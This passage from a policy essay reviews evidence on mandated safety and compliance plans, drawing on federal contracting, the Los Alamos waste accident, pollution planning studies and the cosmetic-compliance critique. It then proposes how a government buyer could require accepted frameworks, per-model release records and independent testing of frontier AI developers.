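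The manual also requires a separate analysis before each hazardous activity. A contractor that plans to lift steel beams with a crane, for example, must list each step, its dangers and how the contractor will control them. The general plan covers the whole project, while preparing the activity analysis makes the contractor think about the task its crew is about to do. Government staff can then visit the site and check the work against the analysis.

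If the contractor does not correct a violation, the contracting officer can stop all or part of the work, and the contractor cannot claim extra time or money for the interruption. This is a strong incentive because idle crews and equipment cost money every day. The threat of a stoppage works partly because the agency usually controls the site and can see whether work has stopped.

The Energy Department has a similar system for the companies that run its nuclear laboratories and weapons plants. Under its integrated safety management clause, a contractor must define the work, analyze the hazards, set controls, work within those controls, and use what it learns to improve. It must submit a description of how it will do this to the department for approval. The department can also reduce the contractor's fee after a safety failure, by 26 to 100 percent for the most serious failures.

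Approval did not prevent a major accident in 2014. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had mixed radioactive waste with an organic cat litter that reacted with nitrate salts in the waste. One drum burst underground at a disposal site in New Mexico and released radiation, and the site did not resume disposing of waste until 2017. Los Alamos had the required safety management system, but its reviewers missed the danger of switching to organic litter.

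The department then gave the laboratory's operator only about a tenth of the fee it could have earned that year. The company continued to run the laboratory until a new contractor took over in 2018. The government could thus cut the fee sharply even though it could not quickly close the laboratory or replace its operator. But the cut came after the damage, and the accident shows how an approved system can fail when nobody checks a small change in daily work.

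This evidence doesn't prove that prior acceptance of a plan makes work safer, because contractors on these sites also face inspections, insurance costs and workplace safety law, which could also contribute to a low accident rate. Research outside federal contracting provides better evidence about plans.

### What research says about planning duties

In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied laws in fourteen states that required factories to plan how to reduce pollution, including the Massachusetts law that Coglianese and Lazer describe. She used federal data on toxic chemicals from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at plants subject to these laws with changes at plants elsewhere.

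Plants that the laws required to plan reduced their toxic releases by roughly 30 percent more than they otherwise would have. They were also more likely to change their products or processes to create less pollution in the first place. The difference lasted about six years after a state adopted its law, then became hard to detect.

This is good evidence that required plans can be useful. Many of these laws did not force firms to carry out their plans, yet firms still changed what they did, probably because planning helped managers see where they were wasting expensive chemicals. Once plants had made the cheap improvements, managers would have found less to improve the next time they planned, which could explain why the effect faded.

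The study relied on plants' own reports of their releases, and a planning duty might have made plants better at estimating releases or more careful about what they reported. It also measured releases in total pounds, which count a mildly harmful chemical the same as a very dangerous one. States that adopted planning laws may have differed from other states in ways the comparison did not fully account for.

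The savings from pollution planning are the main reason for caution about AI. A factory that uses less solvent saves money, but a developer that delays a model usually loses revenue. Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning requirements need closer oversight where a firm's interests differ from the public's. By that reasoning, if no one reads the plans, an AI safety framework should do less good than a pollution plan.

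In the years after the 1996 meat rule, Agriculture Department sampling found salmonella less often. But the rule introduced limits on salmonella at the same time as hazard plans, so the plans may explain only part of the improvement.

A study of workplace safety comes closest to separating the effect of a plan from the effect of review. California has required nearly all employers to have a written injury prevention program since 1991. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2012), by John Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND, examined injury rates after state inspections. When inspectors went beyond the document and cited employers for failing to train workers, correct hazards or investigate injuries, injury rates at those businesses fell by more than 20 percent on average over the next two years.

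Inspectors issued such citations in only about 5 percent of inspections. They often checked only the written program, which the researchers considered the main reason the requirement had not done more. Some of the businesses may have had an unusually bad year and would have improved anyway. Even so, the result suggests that many plan duties have a weak record at least partly because of how officials check them.

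### The case that compliance is cosmetic

The best-known name for the opposing view, "cosmetic compliance", comes from law professor Kimberly Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). On this view, courts and agencies reward companies for having internal compliance programs but cannot easily tell a working program from a cheaper imitation. Companies therefore have a reason to buy codes, training courses and hotlines that look right but change little, and lawyers and consultants have a reason to sell them. If the government then reduces penalties because a program exists, misconduct could even become more attractive.

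Krawiec found little evidence that codes and similar structures reduced misconduct. In a 2002 study in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers tested the assumptions behind the Sentencing Guidelines, the source of the ethics clause's seven elements. They compared large companies' ethics programs with their workplace safety violations. Companies with more of the recommended features did not have fewer violations, and some results were consistent with the programs being window dressing.

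That study is not decisive, because companies with a history of violations may adopt more elaborate programs, which would make the programs look ineffective. An ethics program aimed at bribery may also do little for factory safety. But anyone who expects the seven elements to work on their own has to explain why the study found no benefit.

Research on employment discrimination suggests that a program's effect depends on its contents. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, followed 708 private workplaces over three decades. Diversity training and evaluating managers on diversity did least to increase the share of women and Black employees in management. Giving particular people responsibility for results, for example through a plan and a dedicated staff member, led to the broadest gains. Employers subject to the federal affirmative action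 rules typically put a manager in charge of compliance, and some programs worked better at those employers.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) studied companies that had promised the Environmental Protection Agency to police themselves. It found that companies were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely.

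Krawiec's criticism is therefore strongest where officials give credit for documents alone, as they can when they treat a trafficking plan as a mitigating factor without testing it. It is weaker where someone is clearly responsible and an outsider reviews the work. The risk of compliance only on paper is considerable for frontier AI, because a weak evaluation report can look rigorous to almost everyone who reads it.

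### What an AI buyer could copy

| Program | Main check | What the contractor can lose | Where it has fallen short |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC | Outside or government testing of security controls | Eligibility for a contract | The Pentagon suspended it before outside testing became widespread |
| Business systems | Government audit | The use of 2 to 10 percent of some payments until it fixes the problem | Few audits and late decisions |
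| Subcontracting plans | Approval before award, then progress reports | The value of the shortfall, if it acted in bad faith | Missing reports and a penalty that is hard to prove |
| Corps of Engineers safety plans | Acceptance before work, then site inspections | Time and money while work stops | The agency needs access to the work |
| Energy Department safety systems | Approval of the system | Some or all of its fee | An approved system missed a dangerous change |

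The easiest feature to copy is the requirement that a plan be accepted before a contract is awarded. The central office could accept a developer's framework once, and agencies could not buy from that developer until it did so. The subcontracting rules suggest that officials will usually complete a step if the purchase cannot go ahead without it. A deadline for the office's reply would matter even more under this arrangement, because a slow review could keep agencies from using a better model for months.

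Approving the framework once would not be enough, because it contains little about the next model. The Corps of Engineers' two-part system is a better design. The framework would correspond to the general safety plan, and the release record for each major model would correspond to the analysis of a hazardous activity. Agencies could start using a new model only after the office had accepted its record. The developer could still release the model to everyone else, but the review would happen at a useful time, and a rejection would be a public warning.

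The Los Alamos accident is a reason to also review changes between major releases. A new tool, a different system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or a relaxed filter could matter as much as a new model. Reviewing every change would overwhelm the office, so the developer should flag only those that could affect a threshold or safeguard. The office could check a few unflagged changes to see whether the developer had flagged honestly.

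Outside testing would do more to prevent cosmetic compliance, but its value depends on who chooses and pays the tester. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors commonly reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment that changed the auditors' incentives. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

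The auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Measuring smoke is much simpler than testing an AI model for dangerous abilities, so the effect might be smaller for AI. But the conflict of interest is the same, because the companies that signed the Accord are hiring their own outside auditors, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. A federal rule could have the central office assign the testers and bill developers for the work.

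Drawing on the lessons of CMMC, the government should test AI assessors first, as it does cybersecurity assessors, and confirm that enough of them exist before making their approval a condition of sale. The number of assessments would be tiny compared with the Pentagon's, but skilled assessors would still be scarce. Assessors would also need authority to update their tests without a new rule, since even a one-year delay would make many AI tests obsolete.

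Outside testing would be expensive, though probably affordable for the companies involved. If it cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, the threshold in the state laws, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. A young company that qualified only because it had trained a very large model would have more trouble paying, and the government could cover part of that company's cost. The rule should also separate the cost of testing from the cost of safeguards, so that a company without adequate safeguards could not count the expense of adding them as a cost of testing.

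Withholding payments is the easiest penalty to copy for large contracts. Setting a fixed percentage, with a lower rate for companies that are correcting the problem, would spare officials a long argument over what is fair. The pollution and workplace studies give no direct evidence about withholding. The amounts would also often be small compared with a developer's other interests. Withholding 5 percent of $100 million in annual payments comes to $5 million, which might persuade a vendor to complete a missing test or improve its records, but probably not to delay a model that could earn billions from other customers.

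The damages formula for subcontracting plans is a poorer model. If an AI vendor had to pay only when officials could prove bad faith, it could blame a missed test on a shortage of computing power or a busy schedule. A better penalty would depend on a fact officials can check, such as whether the vendor completed the test by the required date, with a written exception for events beyond its control.

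A statute should also specify which checks the government cannot drop. Congress ordered the Pentagon to build a cybersecurity framework, but the department was still able to suspend outside assessments four months before they became widespread. An AI law could let officials choose the tests but require that someone independent of the developer perform them.
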